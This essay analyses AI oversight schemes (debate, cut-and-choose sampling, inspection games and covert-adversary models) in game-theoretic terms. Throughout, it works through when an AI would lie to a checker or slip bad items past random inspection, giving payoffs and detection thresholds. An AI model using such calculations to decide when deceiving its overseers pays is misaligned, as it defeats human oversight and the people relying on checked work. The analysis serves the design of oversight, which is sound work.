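# Safety guarantees that assume an AI plays for the worst case

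## What does it mean for an AI to play maximin?

A player who follows the maximin rule considers the worst result each available strategy could bring, then picks the strategy whose worst result is best. The rule belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's outcome depends on what the others do. Much of game theory grew from a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928 about two players who both choose this way.

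The rule matters for AI safety because some proposals for overseeing AI systems come with a safety argument that depends on how the AI plays. In debate, for instance, two AIs argue before a human judge. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) rests its case on four claims, one of which is that training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium of the debate game. Similar questions arise for cut-and-choose oversight, where one party prepares a set of items and another picks from it, and for quantilizers, agents that pick at random among the better-ranked actions of a trusted source. If an AI chooses by a different rule from the one a safety argument assumes, the argument may not apply to its behavior.

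### One choice under several decision rules

An AI answers a question, and a checker then reviews the answer. If the AI is honest, it gets a payoff of 2 whether the checker is careful or careless. If it lies, it gets 5 when the checker is careless and 0 when the checker is careful. The AI has to answer before it learns which kind of checker it has.

A *decision rule* is the way an AI turns its options and expectations into a choice. Under maximin, the AI compares the worst payoff from honesty, 2, with the worst payoff from lying, 0, and tells the truth. Honesty is its *maximin strategy*, and 2 is its *security level*, the payoff that strategy guarantees whatever the other players do. Randomizing would not help, because an AI that lied with probability m would average 2(1 − m) against a careful checker, which is below 2 for any m above zero.

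In a chess example from *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (Schmid, 2021), a maximin player chooses a move that wins a pawn against every reply over a move that wins a rook against almost every reply but loses the queen to one.

A maximin AI ignores both how much it could gain from lying and how likely it is to be caught. It would stay honest even if an uncaught lie were worth 5,000, and even if the checker had accepted the last thousand answers without careful review, as long as such a review remained possible. A safety argument that can assume such an AI therefore needs very little checking to ensure honesty.

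Most theories of rational choice do take probability into account. Expected utility theory is the prevailing one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022). Under this theory, each outcome has a utility, which measures how good it is, and a probability, and the agent should choose the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. In the simplest case, utility is just the payoff. If the AI believes the checker is careless with probability p, lying is worth 5p on average and honesty is worth 2, so the AI lies when p is above 40%.

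An AI needs to know more to maximize expected value than to play maximin. *Decision Theory*, a formal introduction to the subject, distinguishes between risk (the agent knows the probabilities), uncertainty (it can reach a judgement about them), and ignorance (it knows nothing about the state of the world). An expected-value maximizer needs at least a judgement about the probabilities, while a maximin player can choose in complete ignorance as long as it knows what could happen.

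The 40% threshold depends on the AI's attitude to risk. *Risk-seeking* means preferring a gamble to a sure payoff equal to the gamble's average. One way to model this is with a utility that grows faster than the payoff, such as its square. With utility x², honesty is worth 4 and an uncaught lie is worth 25, so the AI lies when 25p exceeds 4, or when p is above 16%. Just above that threshold, the lie's average payoff is only about 0.8, yet the AI prefers it to a sure 2. If a risk-averse AI's utility is the square root of the payoff, it lies only when it thinks the probability of carelessness is above about 63%. This is still far from maximin, because the AI will lie if it thinks carelessness is probable enough.

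An AI may also choose without weighing its options at the time. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more frequent. Suppose 70% of the checkers during training are careless. Lies then earn 3.5 on average and honest answers earn 2, so the policy (the learned mapping from situations to actions) shifts towards lying. If that policy then faces a checker who is always careful, it will keep lying for a payoff of 0, at least until someone retrains it. The 40% threshold applies here too, but it describes past checkers, and the AI doesn't need any belief about the present one.

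Honest behaviour in a trial is weak evidence of which rule the AI follows. If testers tell the AI that 10% of reviews are careless, a maximin player, an expected-value maximizer and the risk-seeker with utility x² will all tell the truth, and so will a policy that learned honesty from strict checkers. If testers said 30% instead, the risk-seeker would lie, and at 50% the expected-value maximizer would too.

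The designers can sometimes make these differences irrelevant by giving the AI a *dominant strategy*, one that does at least as well as any other against every possible opponent. The AI in the example has none, because honesty is better against a careful checker and lying is better against a careless one. But if the designers can cut the payoff of an uncaught lie from 5 to 1, honesty has the higher payoff in both cases. The AI will then choose honesty whether it plays maximin, maximizes expected value or seeks risk, and training will reward honesty against any mix of checkers. An argument that establishes dominance needs only the assumption that the AI prefers a higher payoff to a lower one.

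### Von Neumann's theorem

So far the checker has had no aims. Now suppose the game is *zero-sum*, meaning that the checker loses exactly what the AI gains. Careful checking is then dominant for the checker, because it reduces the checker's loss by 5 if the AI lies and makes no difference if the AI answers honestly.

A *best response* is the strategy with the highest payoff against what a player expects the others to do. The AI's best response is to be honest with a careful checker and to lie to a careless one. An *equilibrium*, or Nash equilibrium, is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest. In the zero-sum version of the example, honesty paired with careful checking is an equilibrium. So is honesty paired with a checker who is careless at random up to 40% of the time, because lying still gives the AI no more than 2 on average. The AI never lies in equilibrium, because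 any chance of a lie makes full care the checker's only best response, and against full care the AI does better to be honest. Equilibrium play and maximin play give the same answer here because of von Neumann's theorem.

Let u(x, y) be the first player's average payoff when that player uses strategy x and the opponent uses strategy y, where either may randomize. The minimax theorem states that in every finite two-player zero-sum game

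max over x of (min over y of u(x, y)) = min over y of (max over x of u(x, y)).

The left side is the most the first player can guarantee, and the right side is the lowest limit the opponent can impose on the first player's payoff. By the theorem, the two are equal, and game theorists call this number the value of the game. Conitzer (2012), in *Computing Game-Theoretic Solutions and Applications to Security*, describes the left side as a "paranoid" way to play. The player assumes that the opponent will predict its randomized strategy perfectly, but not the random outcome, and will then do as much damage as possible. In a zero-sum game where players can randomize, moving second with the opponent's randomized strategy in view gives no advantage.

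The highest payoff the row player can guarantee and the lowest ceiling the column player can impose are certain to be equal only if both players can randomize. In one of Conitzer's small games, the row player chooses Up or Down and the column player chooses Left or Right. Up gives the row player 1 against Left and −1 against Right. Down gives −2 against Left and 1 against Right. Without randomizing, the row player can guarantee only −1, and the column player can impose no ceiling lower than 1. If the row player chooses Up 60% of the time, it averages −0.2 against either column. The column player can hold it to that same average by choosing Left 40% of the time. In the honest-or-lie game, the guarantee and the ceiling are both 2 even without randomizing.

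Schmid gives short proofs that equilibrium and maximin coincide in these games. In any equilibrium of a zero-sum game, the opponent plays a best response, which is whatever hurts the first player most, so the first player's equilibrium payoff is already the worst case of its strategy. If another strategy had a better worst case, it would also do better against the opponent's current strategy. The first player would then want to switch, which contradicts equilibrium. Every equilibrium strategy is therefore a maximin strategy. The converse uses von Neumann's theorem. When both players use maximin strategies, the first player's strategy guarantees it at least the value of the game, and the second player's strategy guarantees that it concedes at most that value, so neither can gain by switching.

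In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, one player commits to a strategy first and the other responds after seeing it. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) notes that in finite two-player zero-sum games, Stackelberg play leads to the same answer as maximin and equilibrium play. Equilibrium strategies in these games are also interchangeable, so the payoffs stay the same even if the two players take their strategies from different equilibria.

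None of this automatically makes an expected-value maximizer play maximin. *Why you should minimax in two-player zero-sum games* adds the missing step, a belief about the opponent. If the AI is sure that the checker is rational and well informed, it must expect the checker to hold it to 2 whatever it tries, so honesty is at least as good as anything else. If it thinks the checker is careless half the time, the argument no longer applies, and lying is worth 2.5. The theorem guarantees what maximin play will achieve, but it doesn't show that an AI will play that way.

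Researchers measure the shortfall by *exploitability*, which is how much a best-responding opponent can gain from a player's departure from equilibrium. In the zero-sum example, if the AI always lies, a careful checker can hold it to 0, which is 2 below the value of the game. If the checker is always careless, a lying AI can take 5, which is 3 above it. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) scores AI play by adding the two shortfalls, which would give 5 for this pair. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) takes their average, which would give 2.5. On either definition, the score is zero only at an equilibrium.

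### When the checker has other interests

Real checkers do not lose exactly what an AI gains. Checking takes effort, and an uncaught lie may do far more damage than the AI gains from it. Suppose careful checking lowers the checker's payoff by 1 and an uncaught lie lowers it by 4. The AI's payoffs stay the same. Each cell lists the AI's payoff first.

| | Checker careful | Checker careless |
|---|---|---|
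| AI honest | 2, −1 | 2, 0 |
| AI lies | 0, −1 | 5, −4 |

The AI's maximin strategy is still honesty, since it depends only on the AI's own payoffs. But honesty is no longer an equilibrium strategy. If the AI is always honest, the checker saves effort by being careless. If the checker is careless, the AI does better by lying, which makes careful checking worthwhile again. In the only equilibrium, both sides randomize. The checker is careless 40% of the time and the AI lies 25% of the time, so one answer in ten is a lie that gets through. Schmid's proof fails at the step about the opponent's best response, because the response that is best for this checker is no longer the one that hurts the AI most.

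On average, the AI gains nothing by lying, since its equilibrium payoff of 2 equals its security level. It also loses the guarantee of that payoff, because a checker who happened to be careful throughout would leave it with 1.5. Game theorists have known about this kind of game since the 1960s. *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (Hargreaves Heap and Seven, 2026) discusses an example from the economist John Harsanyi in which equilibrium and maximin both pay the first player 1.5, but only the maximin strategy guarantees it. The equilibrium strategy's payoff falls to 0.4 if the opponent departs from the equilibrium. In such a game it is hard to say why a rational player should prefer the equilibrium.

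Commitment changes the outcome again. If the checker credibly announces that a random 60% of reviews will be careful, or slightly more to break the tie, an expected-value AI that believes the announcement has no reason to lie, and the checker's average loss falls from 1 to about 0.6. This is the Stackelberg equilibrium. *Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) finds the same pattern in a richer model. When the inspector commits to a randomized schedule, the inspected party acts legally while inspections remain, though it would sometimes have cheated had both moved at once. Conitzer reports that the system scheduling checkpoints at Los Angeles airport also used a Stackelberg model, on the reasoning that an attacker can watch the checkpoints for days before acting. The AI that is honest under this commitment is still maximizing expected value. To deter the risk-seeker with utility x²,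 the checker would have to be careful at least 84% of the time.

Outside zero-sum games, then, maximin and equilibrium are separate predictions, and neither is always better for the player who follows it. Maximin can be too cautious. In another of Conitzer's games, the row player can secure 1 by playing Down, but the column player has a dominant strategy against which Down gives the row player 2 and Up gives 3. A row player that used what it knew about its opponent would play Up. Maximin players can also do better than equilibrium players. Hargreaves Heap and Seven construct a three-by-three game in which two maximin players get 6 each, while the only equilibrium without randomizing gives them 5 each. They also point out that when a game has several equilibria, players who aim for different ones can both end up below their security levels, which can't happen to maximin players. These problems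 also arise in zero-sum games with a third player because, as Schmid observes, any game can be made zero-sum by adding a dummy player who only absorbs the surplus.

The requirements of maximin and equilibrium play may matter more than their payoffs when predicting which an AI will choose. An AI needs to know its own payoffs to play maximin, but to work out an equilibrium it generally needs to know the other side's as well. Hargreaves Heap and Seven note that computing an equilibrium can also be much harder, because efficient methods exist for maximin in finite two-player games, while nobody knows a comparably fast general method for equilibria.

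### Where the worst case enters a safety argument

A safety argument can use the term "worst case" without assuming anything about how the AI chooses. Its formula may look the same as the one for an AI that plays maximin, with a maximum taken over a minimum, but the two differ in who does the maximizing and what the minimum ranges over.

In one kind of argument, the AI guards against its own worst case. The maximum is taken over the AI's strategies and the minimum over what might happen to the AI. In the example, the argument is that a lie could end in 0, that the AI avoids strategies that could end in 0 when a sure 2 is available, and that the AI is therefore honest. The second step is a claim about the AI's decision rule. It could be false of a particular system even if the designers had set up the payoffs and the checking as planned, and evidence for it would have to come from that system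 or its training.

The designer can instead guard against the worst AI. The maximum is then over the designer's procedures, and the minimum is over everything the AI might do. Suppose a random 90% of reviews are careful, a careful review always catches a lie, and the AI cannot tell in advance which reviews will be careful. Then on average, at most 10% of answers can be lies that get through. An AI that always lies reaches this limit, and any other AI stays below it. The limit holds whether the AI loves risk, fears it, or answers at random, because it depends on how answers are checked. This is weaker than a guarantee of honesty, because it limits how many lies get through but not how many the AI tells.

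Designers may also guard against the worst facts about the world. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, an essay that separates several motives for pessimism, compares this to how cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. They don't believe this is usual, but a method that works under that assumption will also work in easier conditions. The essay distinguishes this habit from facing an opponent, such as a misaligned AI that may search for any gap the designers have left. Closing most of the gaps achieves little against such an AI. The training process that produced the AI is not searching for ways to do harm, so the risk from training depends on how common dangerous policies are, not just on whether one exists.

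A designer who assumes the worst about the facts still needs a premise about the AI. Suppose trials put the share of careless reviews between 10% and 30%, and the designer plans for 30%. Lying then earns the AI 1.5 on average, while telling the truth earns a certain 2, so an expected-value maximizer tells the truth across the whole range. The risk-seeker with utility x² lies at 30%, because its expected utility is 7.5 from lying and 4 from telling the truth.

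## What does cut-and-choose oversight guarantee?

The name "cut-and-choose" covers two procedures. In *divide-and-choose*, an ancient method of fair division, one party splits something in two and the other takes the part she prefers. In *random opening*, a technique from cryptography similar to methods used in auditing and arms control, one party commits to a set of items and the other inspects a few at random. An overseer could use either with an AI. Both procedures limit what the AI can do, however it behaves. People often expect more, such as a fair split or honest items, but that depends on how the AI chooses.

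### Dividing and choosing

Suppose two people share a cake. The divider cuts it into pieces A and B, the chooser takes one, and the divider keeps the other. Let v(A) and v(B) be what the pieces are worth to the chooser, on a scale where the whole cake is worth 1. Assume values add up, so v(A) + v(B) = 1. If both pieces were worth less than 1/2 to the chooser, their values would sum to less than 1. So at least one piece is worth 1/2 or more to her, and she can take it.

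The proof assumes that the chooser knows which piece she values more, but it assumes nothing about the divider, who could be greedy, clumsy or trying to spoil her share.

Maximin is one way to reach the separate prediction that the divider will cut the cake equally. If the divider cuts pieces worth x and 1 − x by its own measure, at worst it gets the smaller one. The smaller piece is largest when x is 1/2, so a maximin divider cuts equally, and its security level is 1/2.

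A divider that maximizes its expected share rather than its worst-case share will also cut equally if both parties value the cake alike and it thinks the chooser is more likely than not to take the larger piece. Suppose the chooser sometimes misjudges and takes the larger piece with probability c. If that piece is worth a fraction x of the cake, the divider gets c(1 − x) + (1 − c)x on average, which falls as x rises whenever c is above 1/2. For example, a 70/30 cut against a chooser who is right 80% of the time gives the divider 0.38 on average, compared with 0.5 from an equal cut.

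The prediction is less reliable when tastes differ, because a divider who knows the chooser's tastes can often keep more than half by its own measure. Even a maximin divider makes pieces that are equal only by its own measure. If it cares only about chocolate, it will halve the chocolate and may leave all the vanilla on one side.

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea uses a version of cut-and-choose for seabed mining. A developed country that applies for a permit must propose an area big enough for two operations of equal estimated value. After receiving the data, a UN authority has 45 days to pick one part to reserve for developing countries. The applicant mines the other. Since the authority has only estimates, it could pick the worse part without knowing.

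### Two plans from an AI

Suppose an AI draws up two plans and an overseer picks the one to carry out. She gets the plan she judges better, whatever the AI intended. But she is not guaranteed half of anything, because the two plans do not divide a fixed total, and both may be bad.

The AI's caution does not help the overseer either. A cake divider keeps whatever the chooser rejects, so has a reason to make both pieces good. An AI gets nothing from a rejected plan, and the plan the overseer picks affects them both.

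| | Value to the AI | Value to the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Plan 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Plan 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Plan 4 | 3 | 9 |

A maximin AI offers plans 1 and 2 because that pair guarantees it at least 9. An AI that expects the overseer to pick the plan that is best for her makes the same offer, because any other pair would leave it with 6 or less. In both cases the overseer gets 2, although she could have had 9.

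The designers could restore the cake divider's incentive by rewarding the AI according to the overseer's score for the plan she rejects. The AI's reward is then the lower of the two scores, so it does best to offer plans 3 and 4. This works for any AI, cautious or not, that cares more about the reward than about which plan goes ahead. The overseer can also keep the right to reject both plans, so that by her own estimate she never does worse than with no plan.

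Each of these protections depends on how well she judges the plans. An overseer can be wrong about what a plan will do, while someone choosing cake can hardly be wrong about her own tastes. If each of the overseer's estimates may be off by up to d, the plan she picks can be worse than the other by up to 2d, because she may overrate it by d and underrate the other by d. With scores out of 100 and errors of up to 10, she could lose 20 points. If she cannot judge the plans at all, she does no better by choosing than by tossing a coin.

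### Opening items at random

Random opening suits cases where the overseer can judge any one item but lacks the resources to judge them all. The encyclopedia entry *Cut-and-choose protocol* describes a setting where one party tries to convince another that it constructed some data honestly, by an agreed method. *The Cut-and-Choose Game and Its Application to Cryptographic Protocols* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a common use, in which one party prepares n garbled circuits (encrypted versions of a computation) and the other checks a random subset and uses the rest.

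For an AI, the items might be 100 pieces of code. The AI has to commit to all of them before anyone draws the sample, so that it can't change an item after learning which ones the overseer will open.

Say b of the n items are bad and the overseer opens k at random. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to pick k things from n. There are C(n, k) equally likely samples. A sample misses every bad item if all k of its items come from the n − b good ones, and C(n − b, k) samples do. So

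chance of detection = 1 − C(n − b, k) / C(n, k).

With one bad item this simplifies to k/n, since the item is equally likely to be in any position. For 100 items, of which the overseer opens ten, the formula gives:

| Bad items | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 42% |
| 10 | 67% |
| 20 | 90% |

Sampling is much better at catching widespread cheating than at catching an isolated bad item. The overseer would have to open 95 of 100 items to have a 95% chance of finding a single bad one.

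A batch with ten bad items has a 67% chance of failing the check. The chance that a batch that passes is clean also depends on how often the AI cheats, so it can't be worked out from the 67% alone. If the AI put ten bad items into every batch, none of the batches that passed would be clean.

The overseer can limit the average damage without knowing how often the AI cheats. Suppose she discards the whole batch when she finds a bad item. If the batch contains b bad items, the average number that get into use is b times the chance that she misses them all. This average is 0.9 for one bad item, about 3.3 for ten, and about 1.9 for twenty. It never exceeds 3.4 per batch, whether the AI uses a fixed b or picks b at random.

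The calculation assumes that nobody can predict the sample and that the overseer recognizes a bad item when she opens it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) relaxes the second assumption in a model of auditing. An auditor inspects m of n controls and notices a deficiency in an inspected control with probability d, so the chance of finding a given deficiency is dm/n. If the auditor inspects 8 of 20 controls and d is 0.8, the chance is 32% in one audit and 69% over three annual audits. The book recommends raising d or inspecting the controls most likely to be deficient, rather than adding auditors. If d is zero for some kind of flaw, inspecting more controls will never reveal it.

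Cryptographers can get far stronger guarantees because the circuits they check are all meant to be copies of one computation. In an older protocol that Zhu and colleagues discuss, the checker opens half of the circuits, runs the rest and takes the majority result. A cheat has to corrupt enough circuits to change that result without any of them being opened. With n circuits, the chance of this is at most 2^(−0.311n), or about one in a trillion for 128 circuits. In a later design, the checker tosses a coin for each circuit to decide whether to open it, and the result is right if at least one of the unopened circuits is correct. A cheat therefore succeeds only if the bad circuits are exactly the unopened ones. The chance of that is 2^(−n), so 40 circuits give about the same protection.

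Zhu and colleagues treat the choice of how many circuits to open as a zero-sum game. They find that the checker does best by randomizing the number and keeping it secret until the other party has committed. When using a circuit takes 100 times the resources of checking one, their solution involves 514 circuits, of which the checker uses 13 about 95% of the time. The limit on failure holds however many bad circuits the other party includes, so it requires no assumption about how that party decides.

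An overseer can use this method only if an AI can do the same task many times and she can compare the results. If the AI writes a hundred different pieces of code, she cannot take a majority vote among them, so a single bad piece that is not sampled for checking goes into use.

### When the risk of detection deters

A 10% chance of detection may be enough if it discourages the AI from cheating at all. Suppose the AI gains g if it cheats and gets away with it, loses L if the overseer catches it, and gets 0 if it is honest. With a detection chance of p, an expected-value maximizer cheats if

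(1 − p)g > pL,

or equivalently if p is below g/(g + L). With g = 1 and L = 5 the threshold is 1/6, or about 17%. If the overseer opens ten items of 100 and one is bad, p is 0.1. Cheating then brings the AI 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 on average, so it cheats. She could deter it by opening 17 items, or by raising the penalty above 9, although a risk-seeking AI might cheat even then.

Inspection games, the branch of game theory that studies such problems, grew out of arms-control research in the early 1960s. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) derives the same threshold for a country that might break a disarmament treaty. *Timely inspection and deterrence* also counts a violation as deterred when its expected gain is smaller than that of legal behavior. These models need a premise about the inspected party. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) explicitly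 assumes that any violator acts strategically, and looks for inspection schemes that induce legal behavior under that assumption.

Ticket checks on public transport in Munich offer a partial test. Avenhaus calculates that inspectors should check each passenger with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine. Riding without a ticket then costs as much on average as buying one, so passengers are indifferent between the two. In equilibrium, some ride without paying, just often enough for the fines to cover the cost of the checks. The frequency of checks in Munich roughly matched the formula, but the city treasurer complained that inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests this was because the checks were not purely random and because passengers differ in when and how often they travel.

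The threshold also depends on whether an AI keeps its gain when the overseer catches it cheating. In the formula above, the AI loses the gain. If it keeps the gain, it cheats whenever g is greater than pL, and the threshold in the example rises from 1/6 to 1/5. The compliance model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* has this second form, with a firm complying only if complying costs less than the detection probability times what the firm stands to lose.

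False alarms also raise the detection chance needed to deter cheating, because an honest party then risks a penalty too. Avenhaus includes them in his treaty model. If an honest AI faces a 10% chance of a false alarm with a penalty of 2, its average payoff from honesty is −0.2. In the example, the overseer then needs a detection chance above 20% to deter cheating.

Deterrence can also lapse over time. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) points out that inspectors have limited resources and must use them strategically. In von Stengel's model of repeated inspections, the inspected party can count the inspector's visits. Suppose the inspector has one inspection for two periods, and the penalty for a violation equals the gain from it. The inspector's best strategy is to inspect in the first period only a third of the time, because using the inspection early leaves the second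 period unguarded. Random opening avoids this problem within a batch, because the AI commits to every item before the overseer opens any.

### How little checking a maximin AI needs

If the overseer opened only one item in a million, an expected-value maximizer would cheat. A maximin AI would still be honest, because it ignores the odds and compares only the worst results. The worst result from cheating is −5 as long as the sample might include the bad item, and the worst result from honesty is 0.

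This requires an unusually strict form of maximin, in which the AI judges each strategy by its worst single outcome, including bad luck in the draw. Von Neumann's theorem uses payoffs averaged over that luck. An AI that makes one randomly chosen item bad gets an average payoff of 0.4 whichever ten items the overseer opens, while an honest AI averages 0. An AI that plays maximin in von Neumann's sense would therefore cheat.

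False alarms can break the guarantee even in the strict version. If a false alarm brings an honest AI the same penalty that a correct alarm brings a cheating one, honesty and cheating have the same worst outcome. An AI that plays for the worst case then has no reason to prefer honesty, however rare false alarms are.

### Covert adversaries

*Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2007) brought the deterrence assumption into cryptography as a formal security model. It introduced an opponent that is willing to cheat but does not want to get caught. Cryptographers had mostly worked with two kinds of opponent. A semi-honest adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives. A malicious adversary may do anything, and protocols that protect against it were too inefficient for most practical uses. Aumann and Lindell argue that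 many companies and political actors fall in between, because they would cheat if they could but are deterred by the embarrassment of being caught.

The definition includes a deterrence factor, ε. If an adversary's strategy succeeds in cheating with probability p, the honest parties must catch it with probability at least ε times p. The definition cannot require a fixed probability of detection, because an adversary that behaves honestly 99% of the time can be caught at most 1% of the time.

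Opening circuits at random determines ε, the probability of catching a cheater. In the basic protocol, one party sends two garbled circuits and the other opens one of them at random, so ε is 1/2. With ten circuits, nine of them opened, ε is 9/10. Under the deterrence condition, an ε of 1/2 deters an expected-value maximizer if its penalty for being caught exceeds its gain from cheating undetected. At 9/10, the penalty only has to exceed a ninth of the gain.

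The definition assumes nothing about the adversary's motives, although the model is named after one. In a longer version from 2009, Aumann and Lindell stress that it protects even against adversaries willing to risk a high chance of capture. This protection is only a good chance of catching them. Cheating can still succeed, and the adversary may then learn private information or bias the result. Their further claim, that the adversary will not cheat, applies only if it wants to avoid capture and ε is large enough.

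They also decline to assume anything like maximin play. In their view, nobody can take for granted that a cheater would do anything to avoid being caught. They rejected a simpler definition that covers only adversaries whose messages look just like an honest party's, partly because it would offer no protection against an adversary willing to take a one-in-a-million risk of being caught.

Several of their other requirements affect how strong the deterrent is. The protocol must have only a negligible chance of accusing an honest party, since otherwise a guilty one could blame a malfunction. In the strictest of their three versions, a cheat who is caught learns nothing. They compare the looser versions to a law that lets bank robbers keep the money after their arrest.

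In the original covert model, the victim cannot prove the cheating to outsiders. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) identifies this as an obstacle to practical use. Later protocols let the honest party produce a proof that any third party can check, so a cheater may face a larger penalty even if the chance of detection stays the same. *Rational Protocol Design*, by Garay, Katz and colleagues, builds incentives into the analysis from the start by modeling security as a game between a protocol's designer and an outside attacker.

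### Detection without deterrence

An overseer can establish the chance of detection without studying the AI's motives, because she controls the commitment and the draw and can plant known flaws to see how often reviewers notice them. To claim deterrence, she also needs to know what the AI gains by cheating, whether it minds the penalty, how likely it thinks detection is, and what decision rule it follows. In the running example, an AI that maximizes expected value will cheat if it believes the chance of detection is 5%, even if the true chance is 20%. The distinction between detection and deterrence also applies to newer debate protocols that sample the sub-claims of an argument.

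Detection is useful even if it doesn't deter the AI. Suppose an overseer opens ten items from every batch of 100 and stops using the AI the first time she finds a bad one. If the AI puts one bad item into every batch, she will catch one in the tenth batch on average, after nine others have gone into use. The AI can't raise that average by putting more bad items into some batches or by stopping early. Nine bad items may be tolerable if they are bugs that someone can fix later, but if a single one could do irreversible harm, the overseer has to open nearly everything or have good evidence that the AI won't try to insert one.

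## Why should honesty win a debate between two AIs?

An overseer who cannot check an AI's answer herself can have a second AI argue against it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turns this idea into a game. Two AIs see a question, and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Each AI tries to maximize its chance of winning, and one wins exactly when the other loses, so the game is zero-sum. The designers use the verdicts to train both AIs, and after training an AI can answer without a debate.

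The proposal depends on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer could vary by setting.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a judge asking where to go on vacation. One AI answers Alaska and the other answers Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the first AI points out that her passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate never gets to the beaches or the weather, because it follows a single line of argument in which each statement is the best reply the speaker can find. If the first AI has no answer to the point about expedited service, the judge can conclude that Bali is the better choice. But that conclusion is safe only if the first AI would have found a good answer if one existed.

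### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Irving and colleagues also describe a debate about how many prime numbers there are in a range. Suppose the range is 1 to 16, and the judge has time to test one number but not all 16. The true count is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). One AI, the proposer, falsely answers seven. It then has to say how many primes are in each half of the range, and the other AI, the challenger, picks the half whose count it thinks is wrong. The proposer splits that half the same way, and they continue until only one number is left.

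| Range in dispute | Proposer's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, so the challenger wins. The proposer could have put its extra prime somewhere else, but when two counts add up to a wrong total, at least one is wrong, so the challenger always has a false claim to pursue. If the proposer instead answers six and gives the true count at every split, the challenger loses whichever half it picks.

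The judge only has to check that the counts add up and test one number. Each challenge halves the range, so 16 numbers take four challenges and a million numbers take 20.

### The PSPACE result

Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. A procedure runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which is a rough standard for feasibility. Irving and colleagues model the judge as a polynomial-time procedure H that answers yes or no.

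A judge working alone can answer the questions in the class P. If an AI can give her a supporting argument x to check, she can also answer those in NP, which includes many puzzles that seem hard to solve but are easy to check. If a second AI can respond with an objection y, the answer to question q is yes when

there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = yes.

Each further statement adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of statements can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate covers PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is working out perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns. The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, the designers can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play by the debaters leads to the right answer.

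The judge may need to read very little of the debate. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that for any problem in this class, the number of bits she needs to read grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. In one of the paper's protocols, the debaters dispute the output of a circuit, a network of simple logic gates. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other points to a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge checks only that gate. For a circuit with about a million gates, she reads at most 23 bits.

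These results concern optimal play. The statement "there is an x" means that a good argument exists, but not that a debater will make it. In the circuit debate, if the second debater points to a sound gate, the judge accepts the whole computation, even if another gate is faulty. The less the judge reads, the more she depends on the debaters to show her the right part. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as analogies and don't expect practical machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE.

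### The judge is outside the game

A player choosing between two pieces of cake can secure at least half, but the judge of a debate has no comparable move. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, suggest treating her as part of the rules of the game, not as a player. She applies a standard to whatever the debaters show her. The security levels in von Neumann's theorem therefore apply to the debaters, not to her. If a false answer wins, the game between the debaters is still zero-sum, but the judge's loss doesn't appear in the payoffs.

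Even a two-move debate shows the problem. The question is how many of 91 and 97 are prime. The proposer answers, and the challenger then names one number for the judge to test. The right answer is one, because 91 is 7 × 13.

| | Challenger names 91 | Challenger names 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer says only 97 is prime | Proposer wins | Proposer wins |
| Proposer says both are prime | Proposer loses | Proposer wins |

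If the proposer says that both numbers are prime and the challenger disputes 97, the judge tests 97, finds that it is prime, and rules for the proposer. She checks that step correctly, but the false answer wins because the challenger missed the flaw.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) formally defines a debate protocol by specifying an honest strategy for each side. If the claim is true, the honest proposer must be likely to win against every possible challenger. If the claim is false, the honest challenger must be likely to win against every possible proposer. This guarantee assumes that the debater on the right side follows its honest strategy.

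Cryptographers have a similar guarantee for a client who gives the same computation to several servers. In *Refereed delegation of computation*, the client is certain to get the right answer as long as at least one server is honest. The essay *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* argues that a debate judge also has to assume that at least one debater is honest, because she accepts claims about huge computations unless a debater challenges them.

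The debater on the correct side doesn't have to play maximin. In a debate that ends in a win or a loss, a strategy that beats every opponent is dominant, because no strategy can do better than always winning. The proposer in the two-move debate will tell the truth if it sees any chance that the challenger will name 91, whether it plays maximin, maximizes expected value or seeks risk. If it is certain that a lie would succeed, it expects to win with either answer, and even a slight outside interest in the false one could lead it to lie. Outside that case, the judge needs a debater that wants to win and can find the winning strategy.

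### When optimal play is truthful

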